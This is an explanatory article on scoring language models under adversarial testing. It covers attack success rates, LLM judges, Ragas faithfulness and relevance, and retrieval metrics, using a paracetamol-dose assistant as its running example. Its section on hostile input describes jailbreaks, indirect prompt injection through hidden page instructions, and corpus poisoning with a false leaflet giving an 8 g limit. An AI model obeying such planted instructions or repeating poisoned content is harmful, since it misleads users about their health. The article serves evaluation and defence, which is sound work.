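# Automated evaluation metrics for adversarial testing of language models

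## What is being measured when a language model is attacked on purpose?

Automated evaluation metrics score a language model's output without a person having to read every response. Developers use them to check quality, including whether an answer keeps to its sources and addresses the question, and whether the system found the right documents. Security testers use them to decide whether an attack on a model worked. For both purposes, the scorer is often a second language model, called a large language model (LLM) judge. A hospital that uses an assistant to answer questions from the hospital's documents needs both kinds of score, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

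### Answers from retrieved documents

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. As Es, James and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ragas*, the paper behind a widely used set of quality scores, this leaves the model ignorant of later events and unreliable on facts that its training text rarely mentioned. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A user asks a question, a retriever searches a document collection for the passages that best match it, and the model receives the question and those passages, called its context, and writes an answer.

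*Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers prepare the documents before anyone asks a question. Developers cut the documents into chunks and turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a program can search the chunks quickly.

Suppose that someone asks an assistant for patients how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day. The retriever returns five passages, in this order:

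1. what paracetamol treats (headache, toothache, fever);
2. the adult dose: no more than 4 g in 24 hours, at least four hours between doses, and possibly less for people under 50 kg;
3. paracetamol and breastfeeding;
4. taking paracetamol together with ibuprofen;
5. food and alcohol.

The answer makes four claims:

- A healthy adult may take up to 4 g in 24 hours.
- Doses should be at least four hours apart.
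- An adult who weighs less than 50 kg may need a lower dose.
- Taking too much can damage the liver.

The assistant is imaginary, but all four claims are true. The NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, a British health service page for patients, sets the limit at eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours and supports the other three claims. NHS Fife (2025), a Scottish health board, gives the limit as 4,000 mg. Passage 2 supports the first three claims. No passage mentions the liver, so the model must have supplied the fourth claim from its training. A wrong figure could do real damage. *Role of Mitochondrial Iron Uptake in Acetaminophen Hepatotoxicity* reports that overdose of acetaminophen, the American name for paracetamol, is the leading cause of acute liver failure in the United States and that up to half the cases are unintentional.

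### Attack, response, verdict

Red teaming, or adversarial testing, means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find or measure its weaknesses. The practice comes from cybersecurity. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) provisionally defines it as structured testing for flaws and reports that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria. Automated red teaming is easier to define. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes three components. An attack model writes an input designed to achieve some objective, the target model responds, and a judge model decides whether the response is unsafe. The tester then repeats the process with another input or goal.

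Testers usually sum up the verdicts in an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved. The judge may be a rule that looks for phrases of refusal, a trained classifier or an LLM judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the parts in notation that makes the weak point visible. There are *n* harmful requests P₁ to Pₙ. An attack rewrites each request Pᵢ as P′ᵢ, for instance by adding a suffix or by encoding it. The target system L responds, and the judge J returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. With one attempt at each request,

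ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(P′ᵢ); Pᵢ).

The judge compares the response with the original request Pᵢ and not with its disguised form, since the original is what the attacker wants.

Chouldechova and colleagues add a second function, *s*, which returns the verdict that the true success criteria would give. Where a company policy defines bad behaviour, *s* is the ruling of an expert on that policy. A tester wants to know *s* but normally observes only J. An ASR can therefore mislead because the judge misapplies a sensible criterion. It can also mislead when the judge makes no mistakes, because the criterion itself is poor. For example, if misbehaviour were defined as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", a tester could measure it perfectly and learn nothing about safety.

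### Three kinds of hostile input

The attacker may be the user, who sends the model a harmful request. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, uses "jailbreak" only for a prompt of this sort that is meant to get around the restrictions on a model's output. For example, a user might ask the patients' assistant for code that breaks into a computer network and present the request as a scene from a novel.

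In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who never talks to the assistant but hides an instruction in a document or web page that the system will later read. The user is often the victim. For example, a health page might contain a hidden instruction for any AI system to end its answer with a link to a certain shop. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, so a command inside a document can work like a command from the developer. Newer "agentic" systems, which search several times and act on what they find, are more exposed because each retrieval is another chance to pick up injected text (*SoK*, 2026).

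A planted false document works if the assistant relies on its content, and it contains no instruction. For example, a leaflet might put the daily limit for paracetamol at 8 g, double the real figure. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) defines such an attack by two conditions: the retriever must return the planted entry for the question the attacker is targeting, and the entry must then corrupt the output.

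Authors draw the boundaries differently. NIST lists poisoning a knowledge base as a technique of indirect prompt injection, whereas *ToxicRAG* (2026) separates planted misinformation from both injection and jailbreaking. The separation is useful for scoring because a filter that searches documents for commands would miss the false leaflet, which contains none. "Corpus poisoning" covers planting any documents meant to be retrieved and to steer the answer, whether through a command or a false statement.

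Developers have more to distrust when a system uses retrieval, because any content it can retrieve can influence the answer (*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, 2026). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that designers have tended to assume that only users' questions will be hostile, although deployed systems also face hostile documents.

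### Faithful, true, relevant, harmful

An answer is faithful if the context supports its claims, and true if those claims match the world. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) treats the two as independent, so a claim can be consistent with its source but false, or correct but unsupported by it. Machine translation researchers have long judged output by its faithfulness. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), researchers studying automatic summaries counted statements that the source document did not support as hallucinations even when they were correct, which would include the sound warning about the liver.

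The rule is practical because a program can check whether an answer agrees with the supplied evidence using only the answer and that evidence, whereas checking whether it is true requires an outside authority. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) draws this contrast from earlier work. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) instead defines faithfulness as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", which combines truth and agreement with the evidence. The distinction matters when a system is under attack, because the attacker may have supplied the source material. Other research uses "faithfulness" to mean whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, but the term does not have that meaning in the scoring of RAG answers.

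Relevance measures how well an answer addresses the question. Es and colleagues deliberately exclude factual accuracy from it and penalise incomplete or padded answers.

Judges of attacks disagree most about harm, which depends on what happens if somebody acts on the answer. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, distinguish instruction compliance (whether the model did what the request asked) from harmful consequence (whether the output could cause harm). When they labelled responses themselves, they weighted the two criteria according to the severity of the request. For requests about weapons or hacking, a response with steps counted as a success even if the steps would not work. Fake news counted only if it could plausibly do harm, so an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla complied with the request but did not count as a success.

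Each pair of properties can come apart:

| Combination | Case |
|---|---|
| Faithful but false | The assistant repeats the limit of 8 g from the planted leaflet. |
| Faithful but irrelevant | Asked for the daily limit, it reports from passage 4 that adults can take paracetamol with ibuprofen. |
| Faithful but harmful | An assistant at a chemical plant tells an intruder, straight from the maintenance manual, how to switch off the gas alarm. |
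| True but irrelevant | Asked for the daily limit, the assistant replies that Panadol is a brand of paracetamol. |
| True but harmful | A model gives working steps for breaking into a company's network. |
| Relevant but harmless | A model meets a request for fake news with the pizza-powered Tesla. |

### Scoring with and without a reference answer

Reference-based scoring compares the model's answer with a reference answer, which somebody has already established as correct. Reference-free scoring uses only the question, the context and the model's answer. Es and colleagues designed their scores to be reference-free because people who build a RAG system usually have no reference answers and cannot write one for every question that users might ask.

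Many evaluations combine reference-free and reference-based metrics. *Benchmarking Vector, Graph and Hybrid Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Pipelines* (2025) took three reference-free scores from Ragas and added a measure of factual correctness against known answers to multiple-choice questions. *ragR* (2026), a software package, checks faithfulness against the retrieved context but needs a reference answer for context recall, which measures whether the retrieved passages contain enough to support that answer.

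The choice between reference-free and reference-based metrics matters more under attack than in ordinary testing. If the context is a false leaflet that gives a figure of 8 g and the model repeats it, a reference-free faithfulness score compares 8 g with 8 g and finds agreement. Comparing the output with a reference answer of 4 g, written by someone the attacker could not influence, reveals the error. This check works only for questions that have a reference answer.

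### How often a judge is wrong

Testers check how good a judge is by having people label a sample of the same responses and counting how often the verdicts differ. In the following invented sample of 100 attacks, people label 20 as successful.

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: success | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| People: failure | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

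The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real successes that the judge flags as successes, here 16 of 20, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge flags as successes, 8 of 80, or 0.10. Judge precision is the share of "success" verdicts that are correct, 16 of 24, or about 0.67. The ASR based on the judge's verdicts is 24%, while the ASR based on human verdicts would be 20%.

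Precision depends on how often attacks succeed as well as on the judge. If only 5 of the 100 attacks had succeeded, a judge with the same two error rates would on average flag 4 of them along with 9.5 failures, and its precision would drop to about 0.30. Most of the successes reported against a well-defended model can therefore be mistakes, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed.

Simple agreement hides this sort of thing. In the table, judge and people agree on 88 responses of 100, but a useless judge that always answered "failure" would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for it by asking how much agreement chance alone would give. The judge says "success" 24% of the time and people 20%, so chance would produce a shared "success" in 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.048 of cases and a shared "failure" in 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.608, or 0.656 together. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by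 the most that was possible:

κ = (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) ≈ 0.65.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. A judge that always answers "failure" also scores 0.

A judge can produce a plausible attack success rate (ASR) while picking out mostly the wrong responses. Wan and colleagues had one person label 1,040 responses to a single attack method, and the annotator found 48 successes. OpenAI's moderation classifier missed 35 of these and flagged 45 responses that the annotator had not counted. These disagreements nearly cancel, so the classifier's ASR is 5.6%, close to the annotator's 4.6%. But the annotator counted only 13 of the classifier's 58 flagged responses as successes, and kappa is 0.21. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as one explicit reference rather than as ground truth, so some of the disagreement may reflect a different idea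 of harm instead of classifier error.

"Precision" and "recall" are also used in retrieval, where they describe the retrieved passages rather than the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines contextual precision as the fraction of retrieved chunks that are relevant to the question, and contextual recall as whether the context contains everything the answer needs. The paracetamol assistant has low contextual precision because four of its five passages are irrelevant to the question.

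## How is faithfulness to a source scored?

Faithfulness metrics compare an answer with its context. Early metrics counted the words the two shared. Later ones used models trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another, and many developers now use a general-purpose language model to make the comparison.

### Shared words and entailment

Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words, or short runs of words, that two texts share. Counting takes little compute, but it may not capture how the words fit together. "No more than 4 g in 24 hours" and "no more than 24 g in 4 hours" contain the same words, but the second would allow a dangerous overdose.

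An entailment model, also called a natural language inference model, estimates the probability that one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. To score faithfulness, a developer uses the source as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis.

Most of these models were trained on pairs of single sentences and do badly on whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence the document does not support. An entailment model given both texts whole assigned a probability of 0.91 that the document implied the summary. *SummaC* then compares every summary sentence with every document sentence and keeps the highest score for each summary sentence. These scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, with the 0.04 exposing the unsupported sentence. Their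 average, 0.67, is the summary's score.

*TRUE* (2022) compared twelve metrics on eleven datasets in which people had labelled texts as consistent or inconsistent with a source. It scored each metric by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance, here given as a percentage, that the metric rates a randomly chosen consistent text above an inconsistent one. Guessing would score 50. Word overlap averaged 63.8, a large entailment model 81.5, and the sentence-by-sentence method of Laban and colleagues 81.4. A method that turns the generated text into questions and checks whether the source gives the same answers averaged 80.7. On a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, like the two dosage phrases, word overlap scored 51.1 and the entailment model 86.4.

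The best metrics in *TRUE* became less accurate once the source was longer than about 200 words. Five retrieved passages can easily exceed that.

### The Ragas procedure

Es and colleagues used a general-purpose language model, GPT-3.5, both to break up the answer and to check the pieces. Their first prompt contains the question and the answer and asks the model to write one or more statements for each sentence of the answer. The second contains the context and the list of statements, and asks whether the context supports each one. The model writes a brief explanation for each statement before it commits to Yes or No. The score is then

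F = |V| / |S|,

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the model judged to be supported. An answer with no claims, such as a refusal, leaves the ratio undefined.

For the paracetamol answer, a correct run would produce these verdicts:

| Statement | Support in the context | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy adult may take up to 4 g in 24 hours. | Passage 2 | Yes |
| Doses should be at least four hours apart. | Passage 2 | Yes |
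| An adult who weighs less than 50 kg may need a lower dose. | Passage 2 | Yes |
| Taking too much can damage the liver. | None | No |

F is 3/4, or 0.75. The answer loses a quarter of its score for a warning that is true and useful.

The formula also counts a claim that the context contradicts the same way as one that the context leaves out. If the fourth statement had been that adults must never combine paracetamol with ibuprofen, passage 4 would have contradicted it and F would still have been 0.75. A developer has to read the explanations to find out whether the model is adding claims or contradicting the context.

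### What has changed since 2023

The *Faithfulness* page in Ragas' current documentation keeps the ratio but calls the units "claims" instead of "statements". In its example, the context gives Einstein's birthday as 14 March 1879, and the answer says he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The context supports the country but not the date, so the score is 0.5.

The larger changes concern which model does the checking. The documentation's sample code uses GPT-4o mini where the paper used GPT-3.5, and developers can choose another model. For the second step, they can also replace the language model with HHEM-2.1-Open, a small, free classifier that Vectara trained to detect hallucinations. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes both variants under the same formula. Ragas also lets users rewrite the examples in the verification prompt and warns that these can greatly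 influence the output. Two published "Ragas faithfulness" scores may therefore come from different models and prompts, and readers can compare them only if the developers report the model, the prompt and the software version.

Sources can even differ on which statements to count. *Ragas Evaluations*, documentation from the monitoring software company Datadog, describes the last step as dividing the number of contradicting statements by the total. Taken literally, this would make a lower score better, and the paracetamol answer would score 0 instead of 0.75 because no passage contradicts the warning about the liver.

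The original ratio remains in use. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) applied it, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, to answers to 200 questions about telecoms documents in Khmer, the language of Cambodia. The model with the highest faithfulness, 0.859, scored only 0.303 on factual correctness, which compares the answer with one written by experts. Poor retrieval probably explains part of the gap. The retriever placed the right chunk among its top three for only 28.5% of the questions, so the model often had to answer from the wrong passages.

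### Direct ratings and trained claim checkers

A simpler method is to give a language model the context and the answer and ask for a rating. Es and colleagues tried this as a baseline, defining faithfulness in the prompt and asking for a score from 0 to 10. It needs one model call per answer instead of the two their own procedure needs, but it agreed with human annotators less often. The rating also doesn't show which claims are unsupported. They instructed the model to penalise unsupported claims but didn't specify by how much, so a score of 7 has no fixed meaning. When two answers received the same rating, they picked the winner at random.

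Answers contain many claims, so checking them can take a lot of computation. *MiniCheck* (2024) cites an earlier evaluation in which biographies of 110 to 150 words contained 26 to 41 facts each. Checking every fact against five documents took 130 to 205 checks per biography. *MiniCheck* therefore presents a small model trained specifically for this task, with 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

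The small model's developers needed training examples that it could not get right by skimming. They asked GPT-4 to write documents in which a fact follows only from two sentences taken together, and then a second version of each without one of those sentences, so that the fact usually lost its support. The small model was trained on the same claim paired with both documents and had to learn to accept it in one case and reject it in the other.

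On a test set of about 13,000 claims, *MiniCheck* reports a balanced accuracy of 74.7% for its best model and 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Checking the whole set cost $0.24 with the small MiniCheck model and $107 with GPT-4. The MiniCheck model labels each claim "supported" or "unsupported" without giving reasons.

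Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a larger checker, with 8 billion parameters, to return a verdict and an explanation. During training, they rewarded explanations that helped a weaker model reach the correct verdict. Across twelve sets of tasks, *FaithLens* scored 86.4 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. GPT-5.2 scored 86.1, and the difference is too small to rank the two models with confidence. Running *FaithLens* on 1,200 samples cost about $0.10, while GPT-5.2 cost $15.30, about 150 times as much. The costs for both trained checkers exclude training.

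The accuracy figures in the two papers are not comparable. Si and colleagues used a different measure, and they used a cleaned version of the data because earlier work had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had wrong labels.

| Method | What it returns | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | One number from 0 to 10 | One model call per answer |
| Ragas (2023) | A verdict and brief explanation per statement, and the ratio F | Two model calls per answer |
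| *MiniCheck* | "Supported" or "unsupported" for each claim | $0.24 for 13,000 claims |
| *FaithLens* | A verdict and an explanation for each claim | $0.10 for 1,200 claims |

A hospital may also have privacy reasons not to send answers to an outside company. In *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025) keep the two steps of Ragas but run them on compressed versions of openly available models, which a developer can host locally. They use the judge only to label statements as passed or failed, then use ordinary code to divide the number passed by the total of passed and failed. This introduces a small risk, because the code has to find the labels in the judge's output. If it missed the failed verdict on the liver, the score would change from 3 out of 4 to 3 out of 3.

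### Does splitting help?

Ragas depends on splitting, but research on trained checkers gives little reason to think splitting makes verdicts more accurate. In *MiniCheck*, having GPT-4 check the parts of each claim separately raised its accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and doubled the cost to $212. Splitting lowered the small model's accuracy from 74.7% to 73.3%. Si and colleagues repeated the test on ten newer models and checkers, and no score changed by more than half a point.

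Both papers tested single claims, usually a sentence long, and counted a claim as unsupported if any part of it failed. An answer from a RAG system may run to several paragraphs, and a single verdict on all of it would be little help to someone trying to fix it. Splitting the answer into claims shows where the error is. It also supplies the units that F counts, so the score depends on how the text is split.

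Ispas and colleagues give the example of a false answer that Einstein was born in Barcelona, Spain, in 1879. Their splitter produced three statements: he was born in Spain, he was born in Barcelona, and he was born in 1879. If the source confirms only the year, the answer scores 1/3. A splitter that kept "Barcelona, Spain" together would produce two statements, and the same answer checked against the same source would score 1/2.

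### Where the verdicts go wrong

Splitting can also change what the answer claims. Suppose the assistant had written, "Adults may take up to 4 g in 24 hours, even if they weigh less than 50 kg." If the splitter shortens this to "Adults may take up to 4 g in 24 hours", passage 2 supports the statement and the dangerous half of the sentence goes unchecked. Dropping a qualifier can also lower the score of a sound answer. Without the words "who weighs less than 50 kg", the third claim in the paracetamol answer becomes a general statement that adults may need a lower dose, which a strict judge could reject.

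*MiniCheck* tested a fix for sentences that make sense only beside their neighbours, such as those that begin with "it" or "they". GPT-4 rewrote the claims to stand alone, changing between 11% and 57% of them depending on the dataset, but its accuracy as a checker stayed at 75.3%. Missing context of this kind seems to do little harm on average, although the average doesn't show whether the few affected claims are the dangerous ones.

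Some claims can only be supported by combining two passages. For example, if one passage says that a tablet contains 500 mg and another gives the adult limit as 4 g in 24 hours, together they support the claim that an adult may take no more than eight tablets in that time. The method of Laban and colleagues keeps only the single best sentence from the source, so it would probably give this claim a low score. *MiniCheck* also checks each document separately and accepts a claim if any one of them supports it. Developers can join the documents before checking. *MiniCheck* considers this unnecessary but acknowledges that its test data did not require evidence spread across documents.

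Ragas avoids this restriction by giving the judge the whole context at once. The judge then has to find and combine the right sentences in a longer text, which may be harder. Si and colleagues included a dataset of claims that take several steps of reasoning to verify. *FaithLens* and GPT-5.2 both scored 82.9 on it, more than three points below their averages.

An LLM judge may also answer from its training instead of the context. The danger of a paracetamol overdose is widely known, so a judge might answer Yes to the liver claim even though the context doesn't support it, which would raise the score from 0.75 to 1. A judge could also make the opposite error. If the context contained a planted leaflet with a limit of 8 g, the judge might reject that figure as false even though the context supports it. The Ragas prompt asks whether the context supports each claim, but the judge may still rely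 on what it learned elsewhere.

Testers can look for this error by keeping the claim and changing the source. *TRUE* includes VitaminC, a dataset built largely this way. Its creators took sentences from Wikipedia before and after a factual edit, and annotators wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes. A checker that answered from memory would give the same verdict for both versions and be wrong about one of them. The large entailment model scored 88.3 on this dataset, which would be hard to achieve without using the evidence. *TRUE* did not test prompted judges of the kind Ragas uses, so its result doesn't show whether they avoid this error. *MiniCheck* has some protection against it because its training examples pair the same claim with supporting and non-supporting documents.

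### One dangerous claim among twenty

Even if every verdict is correct, F gives each claim the same weight. If |S| is the number of claims and *k* of them are unsupported, then

F = 1 − *k* / |S|.

The seriousness of an error does not enter the formula, and a single error costs less as the answer grows longer. Suppose that the assistant writes a full page about paracetamol with twenty claims taken correctly from the context and one invention, that an adult may take 8 g a day. The score is

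F = 20/21 ≈ 0.95.

The short answer with the accurate liver warning scored 0.75. A developer who ranked the two answers by faithfulness would put the one that recommends a double dose first. With a pass mark of 0.9, the developer would release that answer and block the short one. Averaging across questions makes the error even harder to see, because if 99 other answers score 1, the mean for all hundred is above 0.999.

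Length alone can produce the improvement. An answer with three supported claims and the false limit scores 0.75. If the model keeps the false limit but copies sixteen more facts from the retrieved passages, the score rises to 19/20, or 0.95.

*TRUE* found the same weakness in metrics that average over the parts of a text. It examined 180 examples that at least one of the three best metrics had misclassified, and 21 of them involved subtle inconsistencies, such as one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate sentence. The paper suggests taking the lowest score instead of the average, but acknowledges that this would wrongly reject more texts. In the example from Laban and colleagues, the summary's score would fall from 0.67 to 0.04. With the Yes or No verdicts of Ragas, any answer with an unsupported claim would score 0.

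That rule matches the definition in the Ragas documentation, under which a response is faithful only if the context supports all its claims. By this definition, the answer with the 8 g limit is unfaithful, and its score of 0.95 is the share of its claims that the context supports. Developers can apply the stricter standard without new software by reporting the share of answers that score exactly 1 alongside the average.

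The stricter standard still treats the liver warning and the false dose alike, because both answers now fail. To distinguish them, a score would have to weight claims by what could happen if a reader acted on them, much as Wan and colleagues weighted their labels of attacks by the severity of the request. Someone would have to set those weights for each use, since they can't be derived from the context alone. A hospital might require support for every dose, interval and drug interaction, but tolerate an unsupported remark about what paracetamol treats.

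## How are answer relevance and retrieval quality scored?

The faithfulness formula has no term for the question, so the assistant scores 1 even if it answers a question about the daily limit with the advice on ibuprofen from passage 4. Answer relevance measures how well the answer addresses the question. Retrieval scores measure how well the retriever chose passages in the earlier step.

### From the answer back to the question

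Es and colleagues score answer relevance by working backwards. They give a language model the answer on its own, without the question or the context, and ask it to write a question that the answer would fit. The model writes *n* such questions. An embedding model then turns each of them, and the user's real question, into an embedding, also called a vector. The score is the average similarity between the real question *q* and the generated questions *q*₁ to *q*ₙ:

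AR = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, qᵢ).

Here sim is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

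The method assumes that a reader could guess the question from a good answer. The Ragas documentation page *Response Relevancy* gives the example of a user who asks where France is and what its capital is. A model given the reply "France is in western Europe" can only generate questions about location, so their similarity to the user's question falls. The metric can therefore penalise an incomplete answer without a list of what the answer should contain. Padding can also lower the score, because the model may generate questions about things the user never asked.

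The library generates three questions by default. In its documentation, a direct and correct reply to a question about the date of the first Super Bowl scores 0.917, so even a very good answer may not reach 1. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the answer is relevant. The score also depends on the embedding model. Ros and colleagues advise treating answer relevance as a relative measure for comparing systems under the same set-up.

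### The same score for 4 g and 8 g

The formula uses neither the context nor the correct answer. Suppose one assistant gives the daily limit as 4 g and another as 8 g. A model could write the same three questions from either answer: what the maximum daily dose is, how much an adult can take in 24 hours, and what the adult limit per day is. The similarities below are invented.

| Answer | Similarities | Answer relevance |
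|---|---|---|
| "An adult may take up to 4 g in 24 hours." | 0.96, 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93 |
| "An adult may take up to 8 g in 24 hours." | 0.96, 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93 |
| The four true claims, with the liver warning | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.85 |

In practice the generated questions might differ slightly. An answer containing "8 g" might lead the model to generate a question about whether 8 g is safe. That would change the similarity a little, but nothing in the method makes the change favour the true answer. The fullest answer comes last in the table because it also covers light adults and liver damage, so the model generates broader questions than the user's.

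An honest refusal scores even lower. *ragR* notes that the answer relevance prompt treats "I don't know based on the provided context" as noncommittal and gives it zero. If the retriever fails to find the dose, an assistant that invents 8 g scores 0.93, while one that admits it doesn't know scores 0.

Ros and colleagues found a similar gap in real results when they tested five models on Khmer telecoms questions. Llama-SEA-LION had the second-highest answer relevance (0.831) but the lowest factual correctness (0.217).

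### Three versions of context relevance

Es and colleagues also scored the retrieved passages. They asked a model to copy out, unchanged, the sentences that could help answer the question, or to report that the information was insufficient. The score is

CR = number of extracted sentences / total number of sentences in the context.

The retrieval score is meant to penalise irrelevant text because long contexts cost more to process and models make poorer use of information in the middle of them.

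Suppose each of the five paracetamol passages has four sentences, and the model extracts three from passage 2: the limit, the interval between doses and the remark about people under 50 kg. Context relevance is 3/20, or 0.15. If the retriever had returned only passage 2, the score would be 3/4, although the assistant would have had no more information about the dose. The ratio measures the share of the retrieved text that is useful, not whether there is enough of it. A context containing only the remark about people under 50 kg could score 1 without giving any limit.

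The library no longer uses this ratio. In the method described in Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*, a judge now rates the whole context twice, using differently worded prompts, as 0 (not relevant), 1 (partially relevant) or 2 (completely relevant). The score is the average of the two ratings, divided by 2. Ragas made the change because, according to the documentation, the new method is cheaper and less prone to errors in splitting text into sentences.

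The change may also alter what the score measures. In the documentation's example, two passages give Einstein's date and place of birth and receive full marks because together they answer the question. By that reasoning, the five paracetamol passages could score 1 instead of 0.15 under the old ratio, since they also contain the answer. But a judge could read "completely relevant" as "without irrelevant material" and rate the paracetamol passages 1 out of 2. If each of the two prompts led to a different reading, the score would be 0.75.

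Ros and colleagues used "context relevance" in yet another sense, to mean the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the question and the context. In their comparison of retrievers, the embedding model with the highest similarity between question and top passage, 0.759, placed the right chunk among its top three for only 13.5% of questions. The best retriever had a lower similarity, 0.704, but found the right chunk more than twice as often. Embedding models spread their similarities over different ranges, so a model with higher similarities need not be better at retrieval.

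### Context precision and context recall

Context precision adds the order of the passages. A judge marks each retrieved passage as useful (*v* = 1) or not (*v* = 0). Precision at rank *k* is the share of the first *k* passages that are useful, and Ragas' *Context Precision* averages it over the ranks that hold a useful passage:

CP = Σ (Precision@k × vₖ) / Σ vₖ.

In the running example, only passage 2, the dose passage, is useful. Precision at rank 2 is 1/2, so context precision is 0.5. If the retriever had put the dose passage first, the score would be 1, and the four irrelevant passages after it would not lower it. *ragR* notes that passages below the last useful one never affect the score, so it doesn't measure how much irrelevant material the context contains. The biomedical benchmark mentioned earlier uses "contextual precision" to mean the fraction of retrieved passages that are useful,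 which would be 0.2 in either order.

In Ragas, the judge decides whether each passage is useful by comparing it with a reference answer. If there isn't one, a variant called context utilization compares each passage with the answer the system produced, so the retriever is scored well for whatever the model relied on. If the assistant answers 8 g, for example, the false leaflet that gave it the figure counts as useful. Another variant uses no judge. It compares the identifiers of the retrieved documents with a list of the right ones and reports the share that match, regardless of order.

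The main formula for context precision scores the ranking of the passages and does not include the model's output, so it cannot measure whether the output relies on the context rather than on hallucinated information. The OECD catalogue, which does not vet its entries, lists the metric under robustness on the ground that it does measure this.

Context recall measures whether the retriever missed anything. Ragas' *Context Recall* defines it as

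context recall = claims in the reference answer that the context supports / all claims in the reference answer.

Suppose a pharmacist writes a reference answer with the same four claims as the assistant's answer. The context supports all of them except the liver warning, so context recall is 0.75. The calculation is the same as for faithfulness, but it uses the pharmacist's claims, and an unsupported claim counts against the retriever instead of the assistant. If the pharmacist had written only that the limit is 4 g, the same retriever would have scored 1.

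Context recall also depends on the judge using only the retrieved passages, and the documentation's own example suggests that a judge may not. The reference answer places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and the only retrieved passage says that Paris is the capital of France. The documentation shows a score of 1.0, although the passage doesn't mention the tower. The judge may have relied on knowledge of the tower's location from its training, the same error that can inflate faithfulness scores.

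### Precision at k, recall at k and nDCG

The classical measures of search quality use labels attached to passages instead of a reference answer. For each question, somebody decides which passages in the collection are relevant. Then

precision at *k* = relevant passages among the first *k* / *k*,

recall at *k* = relevant passages among the first *k* / all relevant passages in the collection.

Suppose the hospital's collection holds two relevant passages: passage 2 and a page about overdose, which mentions the daily limit in passing and warns of liver damage. The retriever missed the overdose page. Precision is 0 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 2 and 0.2 at rank 5. Recall is 0 at rank 1 and 0.5 from rank 2 onwards. With only two relevant passages, no retriever could score above 0.4 on precision at rank 5, so a low value doesn't always mean poor retrieval.

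Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, uses grades instead of a yes or no and gives more credit to passages near the top. If *g*ᵢ is the grade of the passage at rank *i*, then

DCG at *k* = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

and nDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the best possible ordering. The logarithm makes a passage at rank 1 count in full, one at rank 2 count for 63% and one at rank 5 count for 39%.

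Suppose that an assessor grades passages from 0 (nothing to do with the question) to 3 (devoted to it and containing the answer). Passage 2 gets 3, the other four retrieved passages get 1 because they concern paracetamol but don't give the limit, and the overdose page gets 2. The retriever's ranking has the grades 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, which give

DCG at 5 = 1 + 1.89 + 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.39 = 4.21.

The best ordering has the grades 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and a sum of 5.58, so nDCG is 4.21/5.58, or 0.75.

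More than half of the retriever's 4.21 comes from passages that don't answer the question. If grade 1 counted as zero, nDCG would drop to 0.44. Another common version of nDCG replaces each grade *g* with 2^g − 1, which gives the top grade more weight and produces a score of 0.66. A published nDCG is hard to interpret unless the developer states which version was used.

The next table shows the measures for three retrievals: the original order, the same passages with the dose passage first, and five copies of the dose passage. In the last case, the collection's six relevant passages are the five copies and the overdose page.

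| Measure | Original order | Dose passage first | Five copies | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context relevance (2023 ratio) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.75 | The question and context only |
| Context precision | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | A reference answer, or the system's own answer |
| Context recall | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | A reference answer |
| Precision at 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Labels for the retrieved passages |
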